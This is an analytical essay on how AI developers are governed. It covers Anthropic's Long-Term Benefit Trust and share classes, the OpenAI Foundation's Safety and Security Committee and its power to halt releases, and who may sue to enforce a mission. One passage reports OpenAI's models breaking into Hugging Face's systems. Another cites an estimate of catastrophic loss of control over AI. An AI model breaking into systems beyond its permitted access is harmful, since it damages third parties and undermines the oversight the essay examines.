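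This stability does not seem to reduce the firms' profits. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared 97 listed companies controlled by foundations with 199 others of similar size in the same industries, using data from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-controlled companies' annual return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. The Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations helped fund the study.

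Founders may be more likely to give a foundation a company that is already doing well. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder could predict profits that far ahead. This is reasonable, but the sample may leave out foundations that lost or sold their companies early, which would make the survivors look better.

Profit is also a poor measure of whether a company serves its mission. In *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies had better environmental and social ratings than similar firms, and that they kept up their environmental and social work during the financial crisis. These results are closer than profit to what a mission trust is supposed to achieve, although such ratings would be of little use in judging the risk from an AI model.

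Research on foundation-owned companies also bears on who should serve as a trustee. The Yale law professor Henry Hansmann presented data on 121 such companies in Denmark at a Tinbergen Institute seminar in 2012. Hansmann and Thomsen found that the companies did better financially when there was more distance between the foundation's board and the company's managers. They suggest that distance makes board members judge the business as an outside owner would. Patagonia's overlapping roles reduce that distance.

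### Why AI developers may be different

Researchers disagree about why foundation-owned companies do well. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, credit the companies' sense of purpose. Eldar and Ørberg think this explanation treats two kinds of company as one. They argue that the foundations behind Novo Nordisk and Rolex own businesses to earn money for charity, and that those businesses pursue profit much as their competitors do. Other nonprofits control a company so that the company itself serves a social aim, as OpenAI's charity did before the 2025 restructuring. If Eldar and Ørberg are right, the Danish results mostly describe owners who wanted profit, so they are weak evidence about trustees who may have to turn down profit.

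The foundation model also depends on a company being able to pay for most of its own growth, which is why Thomsen and colleagues warn that it does not suit every company. A brewery can expand slowly out of its profits, but leading AI developers raise tens of billions of dollars from outside investors. Eldar and Ørberg see such investors as the main threat to a company's social mission, and would rather have the law protect nonprofits from them than from founders or donors. Schröder and Thomsen's results lend some support to this concern. Among foundation-owned companies, listed ones earned less on their assets and invested less than private ones, possibly because outside shareholders wanted quick results.

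Most industrial foundations aim to preserve the business, so a brewery that lasts 150 years is a success. A trust that oversees an AI company for humanity's benefit might have to let the company fall behind a less careful rival, or even close. The company's survival would then be poor evidence that the trustees had done their job.

### Whether a court could recognise a breach

"The benefit of humanity" is at least as vague as the aims that failed in *Re Astor*. It would probably still be a valid purpose in Delaware, because it is not impossible to attain. But an enforcer would have to convince a judge that the trustees had broken their duty.

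Some breaches would be easy to prove. A judge would not have to decide what is good for humanity to rule against a trustee who sold their vote to an investor, or who re-elected the whole board without reading anything about its record. Judges regularly hear cases about disloyal and careless trustees.

An honest decision would be much harder to challenge. Suppose the trustees re-elect directors who released a powerful model early, and the enforcer objects. To decide who was right, the judge would have to weigh patients alive now against future people, as the representative does in the invented example of a delayed release. Most judges would probably avoid that choice and apply something like the business judgment rule, which protects honest and informed decisions. The trustees would then lose only in an extreme case, such as knowingly backing directors who planned to help a small group seize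 power.

A founder could make the trust easier to enforce by adding specific duties to the broad purpose. The terms might require the trustees to get an independent estimate of the risk from the company's planned models before they elect directors. They might also forbid the trustees to support any director who had approved a release above a fixed level of risk. A judge could check compliance with both duties from the documents. But a limit written today may make little sense for the models of 2036, so someone needs the power to change it, and that person could also weaken it. Cayman law is more flexible, because a STAR trust's terms can let a named person decide what an unclear purpose means, and a court can settle the question if that fails.

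Clear duties are of little use if those who can enforce them don't want to sue. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company and certain groups of its long-term shareholders can enforce Anthropic's trust. These parties have an obvious reason to act against trustees who give up too much profit, but much less reason to act against those who do too little for everyone else.

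## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single share in Anthropic. The share carries no right to profits, but it lets the trustees choose four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic created this class of stock in 2023 and added new voting rights around it before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The new rights give the seven co-founders a great deal of influence and outside investors little.

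### The five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic set out the rights of each class in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
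|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires one; the shares generally become Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires them | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company that the co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including elections for the other directors | No |
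| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust chooses four directors. With 50.1% of the voting power, the founders can normally fill the other three seats and decide any proposal that goes to shareholders. Selling more Class A stock does not dilute that majority, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trustees and the founders can therefore elect the whole board without any votes from public investors.

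A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes generally follow the Class A holders' votes. Dario Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive, might have some extra influence in that case, because two charities that own shares have irrevocably given him their votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes these agreements.

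### How a decision reaches the trustees

The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, as its prospectus states. They elect directors and give advice. The directors supervise the managers, who decide with their staff how to train, price and release models.

The trustees normally have nothing to approve when Anthropic releases a new model. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the process. A team at Anthropic first examines whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the risk assessment and the plan for the model are good enough. A committee of the board helps to oversee safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris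 Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both of them.

Anthropic's safety policy requires both the board and the trust to approve a model's risk report if the company wants to go ahead mainly because the model would add little to the risks that other developers create anyway. An outside check is sensible here because every developer in a race can make the same argument about the others. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, and this approval requirement is the clearest example. But the requirement comes from company policy rather than the trust's share, so it is probably easier to change than the trust's power over the board.

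The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the rules as they stood before the offering. Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, for example, or before a majority of its shares changed hands. loops assumes that the notice was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors.

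Acting through directors is slow, though. Like all directors, those the trust elects have to use their own judgment rather than follow the trustees' instructions. If they support a release that the trustees consider dangerous, the trustees can remove them, but customers may have been using the model for weeks by the time new directors take their seats.

### The director whom employees can reject

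The trust has less freedom over one of its four seats than over the other three. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the trust's directors is the "designated" director. When the trust chooses this person, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the company's employees.

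A check on one seat can change the result of a vote because the trust has a majority of only one. Suppose the trust's directors want to delay a model and the three directors the founders elected want to release it. If all four of the trust's seats are filled, its directors win four to three. If the employees have rejected the designated candidate and the seat is empty, the vote is tied three to three. Under the rules before the offering, the chief executive would normally have broken the tie.

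The nominating committee is not independent of management either. The American stock exchange Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a senior manager to help decide whether to contest one of the trust's choices.

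There are good reasons to have some check on the trustees, since without one a few people whom nobody outside the trust elected could replace most of the board of a very large company in a day. The check could also help the public. If the trustees tried to remove a cautious designated director for no good reason, the employees could keep the director in place, provided the committee first referred the matter to them.

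How employees would vote is hard to predict. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Anthropic's staff may have different priorities, but many technology employees own shares in their company and lose money when a delay lowers the share price. Rijo also reports that employees lose their voting stock if they leave for a competitor, so someone who resigns over safety and joins a rival cannot use that stock against the company.

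### What a delay would cost

Sharma argues that the power to stop a release has limited use unless the company can afford the delay. He suggests that before boards approve a launch, they ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay.

Anthropic could probably afford a delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put its cash at $131 billion before the offering. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company expected to net about $117 billion more from the offering and a simultaneous private share sale. A delay is unlikely to wipe out a whole quarter's revenue, because customers could keep using the older models. Even if it did, the loss would be about 7% of the combined $248 billion, based on revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

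Other costs are harder to measure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it would still owe during a delay. Google has about $10 billion left to provide under a financing agreement, and Rijo reports that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets. A rival might also take customers during the delay. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. If he is right, directors could afford to delay a model for safety reasons, but they might have to overrule the managers' strategy.

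### Who the trustees are

The trustees choose their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement that Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, had joined them. Each trustee serves for a year at a time. The trustees are paid for their service but own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits, according to its announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment.

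This protects the trustees from investors better than from the company. Investors cannot remove a trustee whose decisions cost them money, and trustees gain nothing when the share price rises. But the company takes part in discussing who the next trustees will be, while the people the trustees are supposed to consider, including everyone outside the company, do not. The short terms add to the problem because a trustee who annoys the others can be off the Trust within a year.

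In late October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one empty place:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who works in global health and was a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, who joined in July 2026
- Richard Fontaine
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that month

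Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the trust in January 2026, according to Anthropic, but was no longer listed as a trustee by late October. When Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, two of the four trustees had served for less than four months. New trustees, however capable, have had little time to learn how the company works or which of its managers to trust.

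Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees is mainly known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

His description seems fair, though it is partly a criticism of the trustees' mandate. Anthropic created the trust to help it balance its goals as a public benefit corporation, and safety is only one part of that balance. Anthropic said that Bernanke would help it anticipate how AI affects workers and economies, which is reasonable expertise for a trustee to have. Experienced people can also judge whether directors are honest and careful without being able to test a model themselves. They could take technical advice, perhaps from outside testers such as the nonprofit METR, which has staff working inside Anthropic.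 But their lack of technical expertise is a weakness when the company's experts tell them that a model is safe and they have to decide whether to believe it. At least one trustee should be able to question such a claim in detail.

### Appointments and empty seats

So far, the trust has mostly used its power to appoint directors. It elected Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. It also elected Jay Kreps, who resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops.

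The trust has been slow to fill its board seats. Its right to elect a majority was due to take full effect in November 2024 under an earlier version of the company's certificate of incorporation, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), a page on the reference site Longterm Wiki. The trust seems to have had four directors on the board for the first time in April 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan. Kreps left the following month, and his seat was still empty in late October. The trust's directors therefore appear to have been a majority for only a few weeks in the almost two years since November 2024.

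The empty seat left the board evenly split, with three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders, so the chief executive could break a tie between them. The trust lacked a majority because its trustees had not filled the seat, not because an outside investor or hostile manager had taken the majority away. In a description of the structure with little other commentary, loops wrote that the trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat".

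The delay may have good explanations. Few people have the experience to direct a company like Anthropic, and many who do have money in its customers, suppliers or rivals. The trustees may also have thought a bad appointment worse than a late one. But the trustees have not had to justify the delay to anyone outside. A fixed deadline, after which an independent person made the appointment, would have prevented most of the problem.

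The trustees have one regular opportunity to explain themselves. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year, twice as often as Delaware law requires. The commentary would be more useful if it always listed the vacancies, the advance notices the trust had received and the risk reports it had approved or refused.

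### Changing or ending the trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust was meant to offset the weakness of public benefit corporation status by giving directors a reason to consider the public at "key junctures", when the company's decisions would affect people far outside it. Anthropic never meant the 2023 design to be permanent. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the trust, wrote that Anthropic regarded it as "a kind of modest experiment".

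Morley and colleagues described several ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees, which Morley and colleagues called a failsafe for the shareholders' interests. The majority needed would rise over time, as people gained experience with the trust and the technology became more powerful. According to Longterm Wiki, one threshold from 2023 was 75% of the voting shares, excluding some shares, though separate majorities of the founders' and investors' stock could also approve a change. The 75% threshold rose to 85% in November 2025.

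Critics thought this failsafe might make the arrangement pointless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported similar criticism from Harvard Law School.

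An 85% threshold is harder to reach than these criticisms suggest, because anyone with slightly more than 15% of the relevant votes could block a change. Founders and sympathetic employees might well have held that much. The essay's complaint about secrecy was stronger, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement and outsiders could not check how the thresholds worked or what else the agreement allowed.

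The founders' voting power has made a takeover by investors much less likely. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve this control. Everyone else now has at most 49.9% of the general votes, so outside investors cannot win an ordinary shareholder vote when the founders agree, let alone reach 85%. Anthropic's prospectus justified the founders' power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

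It also means that the public now depends more on the founders. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic indefinitely and writes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The vote on the designated director would let them do this for one seat. His point would be much more serious if the two groups could also rewrite the trust agreement, because the people the trust is meant to supervise could then end the supervision.

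The 85% figure may no longer apply. In early October 2026, loops read Anthropic's newly amended certificate and found no clause that let other shareholders overrule the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, and asked Anthropic to publish that agreement, which it did on 26 October. Rijo lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the prospectus. The trust agreement's amendment clause matters more to the trust's independence than Anthropic's statements about the trust's purpose.

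Anthropic has also planned for a time when the special shares no longer exist. It says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", Reuters reported. If somebody with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. Those rules alone offer little protection, which is why Anthropic created the trust.

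Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years. About a third of the seats would come up for election each year, so a newcomer would need at least two elections to win a majority. Mowshowitz thinks the trust will then run Anthropic. Each generation of trustees chooses the next, so the present trustees and their habits could matter more in twenty years than they do now.

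### Who can take the trustees to court

The published agreement sets precise conditions for shareholders to enforce the trust, a right that Morley and colleagues had described only in general terms. According to Sharma, the company, the holder of the Class F share, and the trustees who vote the trust's share can all enforce the agreement. Other shareholders can do so only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of certain votes continuously for a year and keep that much until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own.

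Very few investors could meet this condition. Before the offering, Reuters reported that Anthropic was expected to be valued at $1.5 trillion. If every share carried a vote, a 10% stake would be worth $150 billion. Some shares have no vote, but even if half had none, the stake would be worth $75 billion. An investor who bought shares in the offering could not qualify before November 2027 in any case.

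The condition prevents small investors from harassing the trustees with lawsuits whenever a release is late. But it leaves enforcement mostly to the company, its founders and very large investors, who are unlikely to complain that the trustees were too lenient. The most promising plaintiff is probably a trustee who disagrees with the others, if the agreement lets one trustee act alone. That trustee would know what had happened and would have no shares to protect.

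Members of the public cannot enforce the agreement, and neither can a group that campaigns for future generations, unless it owns a tenth of the votes. Delaware's attorney general supervises OpenAI's charity on the public's behalf, but she does not supervise Anthropic's trust because it is not a charity.

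## OpenAI's controlling charity

A controlling charity can choose the people who run a business. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group in this way, much as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. But the Foundation also owns a large part of the company, gives money away and answers to public officials. A purpose trust such as Anthropic's usually does none of these things.

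| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake in the company | None | Roughly a quarter |
| Directors it chooses | Four of seven | All |
| Direct power over a model's release | Normally none | A committee of its board can halt it |
| Grants | None | At least $1 billion planned in the year from March 2026 |
| Outside supervision | Only people with rights under the trust agreement | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |

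OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion, when it completed its restructuring in October 2025. The company has since raised $122 billion from investors. Not For Private Gain estimates that, if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation now owns about 22% of a more valuable company, a stake worth roughly $190 billion. The $1 billion in planned grants is less than 1% of that. American law would require a private foundation with that stake to spend about 5% of it, or $9.5 billion, a year.

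The Foundation's grants go to medical research, help for workers and communities, and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI and spreading its benefits. The grants are the most visible part of its work, but people who will never receive one depend more on the Foundation's control of the company.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The charity has used its strongest power once, on 17 November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about AI safety, according to Stokel-Walker.

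The directors could dismiss Altman with only a vote, but for the decision to last, they needed employees who would work for someone else and investors who would keep paying for computing power, and they had neither. The charity's beneficiaries, all of humanity, had no comparable way to support the board.

Because safety was not the main issue, the episode is weak evidence about how employees would react if the board stopped a dangerous model. Some might well support it. Delaying a model is a much smaller step than removing a popular chief executive, and costs employees and investors less. The power to delay a model may therefore be easier to use than the power to dismiss people.

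### What changed in October 2025

The charity had more legal control in 2023 than it has now. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the two structures. Before the restructuring, the mission came ahead of profit in all of the company's decisions, a cap limited investors' returns, and the charity alone was to govern AGI. Now the mission takes priority only on safety and security, the cap is gone, and the charity has no separate right to decide what happens to AGI.

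The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained written terms before they let the restructuring go ahead. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or create new shares that carry votes on directors.

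Other shareholders can also remove directors if holders of two-thirds of the shares agree, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements. When the Foundation held 26% of the shares, they would have needed about 90% of the remaining shares to remove a director it wanted to keep, assuming one vote per share. They could not have reached that without Microsoft, which then held roughly 27% of the company. If the Foundation's stake is 22%, the figure falls to about 86%, and it would fall further if OpenAI sold more shares.

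OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, they may not consider shareholders' financial interests in these decisions. A director who approved a risky release to protect revenue would break this rule.

Under the rule, a director could still honestly believe that a fast release serves humanity because people would get its benefits sooner. Ebrahim told Fortune that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission explicitly mentions safety. The certificate does make safety a separate question, but the directors still have to answer it by asking what benefits humanity.

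The company must also follow the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that this promise was not in the certificate, and argued that it would have to be there to be legally binding. OpenAI has said little publicly about what would lead it to keep the promise.

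### How the safety committee can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but can attend all of the Group's board meetings and must receive any safety information the Group's directors receive.

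Most of the work on a release happens inside the company, where a Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, describes the SSC as having the final say.

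These accounts are compatible if the committee can overrule Altman, but they leave open what happens when the committee does nothing. A model has to wait for a busy committee if every release needs its approval, but can be released without a decision if the committee can only object. The agreement with California gives the committee an "effective approval right", which suggests that the company has to wait. The contract containing that right is not public.

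In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had promised in August to revise the policy but had not updated it since April 2025, so it did not reflect the committee's place in the Foundation or its power to stop a release.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, and this had also caused delays. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

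This is stronger evidence of oversight than Anthropic's trust has produced, since the trust's public record consists mostly of appointments. It also suggests that the committee reviews models routinely. But OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A week's wait for missing test results would be much weaker evidence of oversight than a three-month delay over a serious danger. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, because the company may respect the committee or the committee may have asked for very little. OpenAI could publish a short account of each delay after releasing the model.

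### Nine directors on both boards

When Not For Private Gain published its September assessment, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap helps the mission and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance".

The Danish evidence on foundation-owned companies supports more distance between a foundation's board and the company's managers, although shared directors know the business well and a separate board might struggle to get information from the company.

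Directors who sit on both boards must consider only the mission when either board decides a safety question. The overlap matters most when the Foundation has to judge the company's directors. If OpenAI Group's board ignored a serious risk and someone proposed that the Foundation remove its members, nine of the Foundation's eleven current directors would be voting on their own conduct or that of close colleagues.

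The attorneys general required shared directors to attend annual training on their duties to each board. Training can remind directors whom they serve, but the same people still vote on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of ten directors with commercial links to the company or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first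 year.

The OpenAI Foundation welcomed Vélez and Vince for their experience of leading global institutions through technological change. A bank that relies on OpenAI also has good reason to want reliable models. But as a customer, it may not want to upset an important supplier, which a safety decision could do. The agreement requires most directors on OpenAI Group's board to be independent, but lets the board decide whether a director's outside interests compromise their judgement.

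### Who does the committee's work

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive.

The company has to lend employees to the Foundation and give it access to research and models, all free of charge, to the extent that the Foundation reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the board could probably fix that. But staff on loan would depend on the company for their careers, so the committee needs at least a few experts whom the Foundation hires and pays itself.

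Taylor seemed to see oversight as a smaller part of the Foundation's job. When he was asked in the Musk trial whether it had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the charity a "grantmaking organization". His answer reasonably describes who does the research, but it is less reassuring from the chair of the charity's board, because the charity has to check that research and can stop a release.

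Without staff, the committee depends heavily on what the company's employees tell it. There is some dispute about how well OpenAI has maintained the teams that inform it. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI, later appealed to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. This is one side of a dispute, and they acknowledged that other versions were circulating. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would be a problem for the committee, which has few ways besides hearing from staff to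 learn about a risk that managers have missed or played down.

### What counts as "safety and security"

OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", which determines the scope of both the committee's veto and the rule that directors consider only the mission. The agreement with California covers the company's practices in "model development and deployment", so the committee's authority appears to include training and internal testing as well as releases. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

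Other decisions are harder to classify. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and regrets that the rule on the mission does not explicitly cover lobbying. A successful campaign against a safety law could affect the public more than releasing one model. Managers could also present a cut to a safety team as an ordinary budget decision.

Two unpublished documents would clarify much of this: the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority, and the contract that gives it the approval right. The company must send the contract to California's attorney general, so officials should be able to check its scope, but the public, whom the Foundation exists to benefit, cannot.

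### The charity's interest in a higher share price

The Foundation also has a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that will give it "significant additional equity" if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the SSC towards speed.

Even without the warrant, if a delay lowered the share price by 10%, a stake of $190 billion would lose $19 billion in value. That is 19 times the minimum the Foundation planned to give away in its first year of large grants. The directors would not lose this money personally, but a conscientious director might still hesitate to support a delay, because the money could pay for a great deal of medical research.

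Anthropic's trustees do not face this conflict because their trust has no stake. OpenAI's rule against considering shareholders' financial interests should help. The Foundation is a shareholder, so the rule, read literally, forbids directors to consider how a safety decision would affect the value of the Foundation's shares. Someone could reply that the grants are part of the mission, and the agreement does not clearly settle the point. A published policy requiring the SSC to ignore the value of the stake would settle it.

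### The terms after a year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the agreed terms and judged OpenAI compliant with five. It presumed compliance with another eight, largely because it had seen no public sign of a breach. It considered three potentially broken: the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, the duty to give the charity enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were unresolved or only partly met. The campaigners had opposed the restructuring, so their doubts are unsurprising, but any outsider would have had trouble checking many of the terms.

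One of the unresolved terms required a second director who would serve only the Foundation, by late October 2026. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to the Foundation, he joined the SSC and may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

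Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's version of the term, which only requires two directors who serve only on the charity's board. California's version refers to a "current" director, and OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there. But Christiano was new, so nobody left the company's board. This makes little numerical difference, and his expertise probably matters more. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the requirement, but calls this the bare minimum.

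Christiano is unlikely to reassure the public just to please the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% within three years and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

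OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report on the mission by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The report would have given outsiders something to verify. The agreement requires public reports "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI may argue that it still has time. Anthropic, which made no such agreement with an attorney general, has published its report for 2026.

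California's attorney general has sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face breach. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that it filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026. Its finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the offering. The company cannot reduce the Foundation's special voting rights without the Foundation's consent, and the Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before consenting. But most of the people making that decision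 for the Foundation would also be directors of the company.

A public offering could make the SSC's powers easier to check. Anthropic published its trust agreement only when it filed its prospectus, and OpenAI may likewise have to disclose more of its arrangements. The most useful disclosure would be the contract between the Foundation and the company, because investors and the public could then see which decisions the SSC can stop.

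## Who may sue when a mission is broken

If OpenAI Group's directors approved a dangerous release to protect revenue, they would break a rule in the company's certificate of incorporation. A nurse in Manila could not sue them, even though the charity that controls the company exists partly for her benefit. Only a few people have standing to enforce a charity's purpose, and the most important is usually the state attorney general.

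### Why a charity's beneficiaries cannot sue it

If anyone a charity serves could sue it, a charity for all of humanity would have eight billion possible plaintiffs. One might demand a faster release of an AI model and another a slower one, and settling with the first would not stop the second from suing. The charity would have to pay its lawyers with money meant for its purpose. American law avoids these problems by giving the claim to a public officer, who can sue once on everyone's behalf.

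Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's Supreme Court allowed trustees to sue as well. A federal judge recounts the case in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. The California court saw practical problems in relying on the attorney general alone. It still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation", but it expected such suits from the general public, not from trustees, who are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs.

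Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code now gives standing to a charity's directors and officers and to people with a contractual or property interest in its assets. The attorney general can also authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue on the public's behalf.

Judges also hear cases from people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of the law that American judges often follow, counts donors who set up such a trust among these people. The previous edition, from 1959, excluded them. In a 2005 case, the court let a donor sue after the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted the donor's money for a professorship in heart surgery but did not hire anyone qualified.

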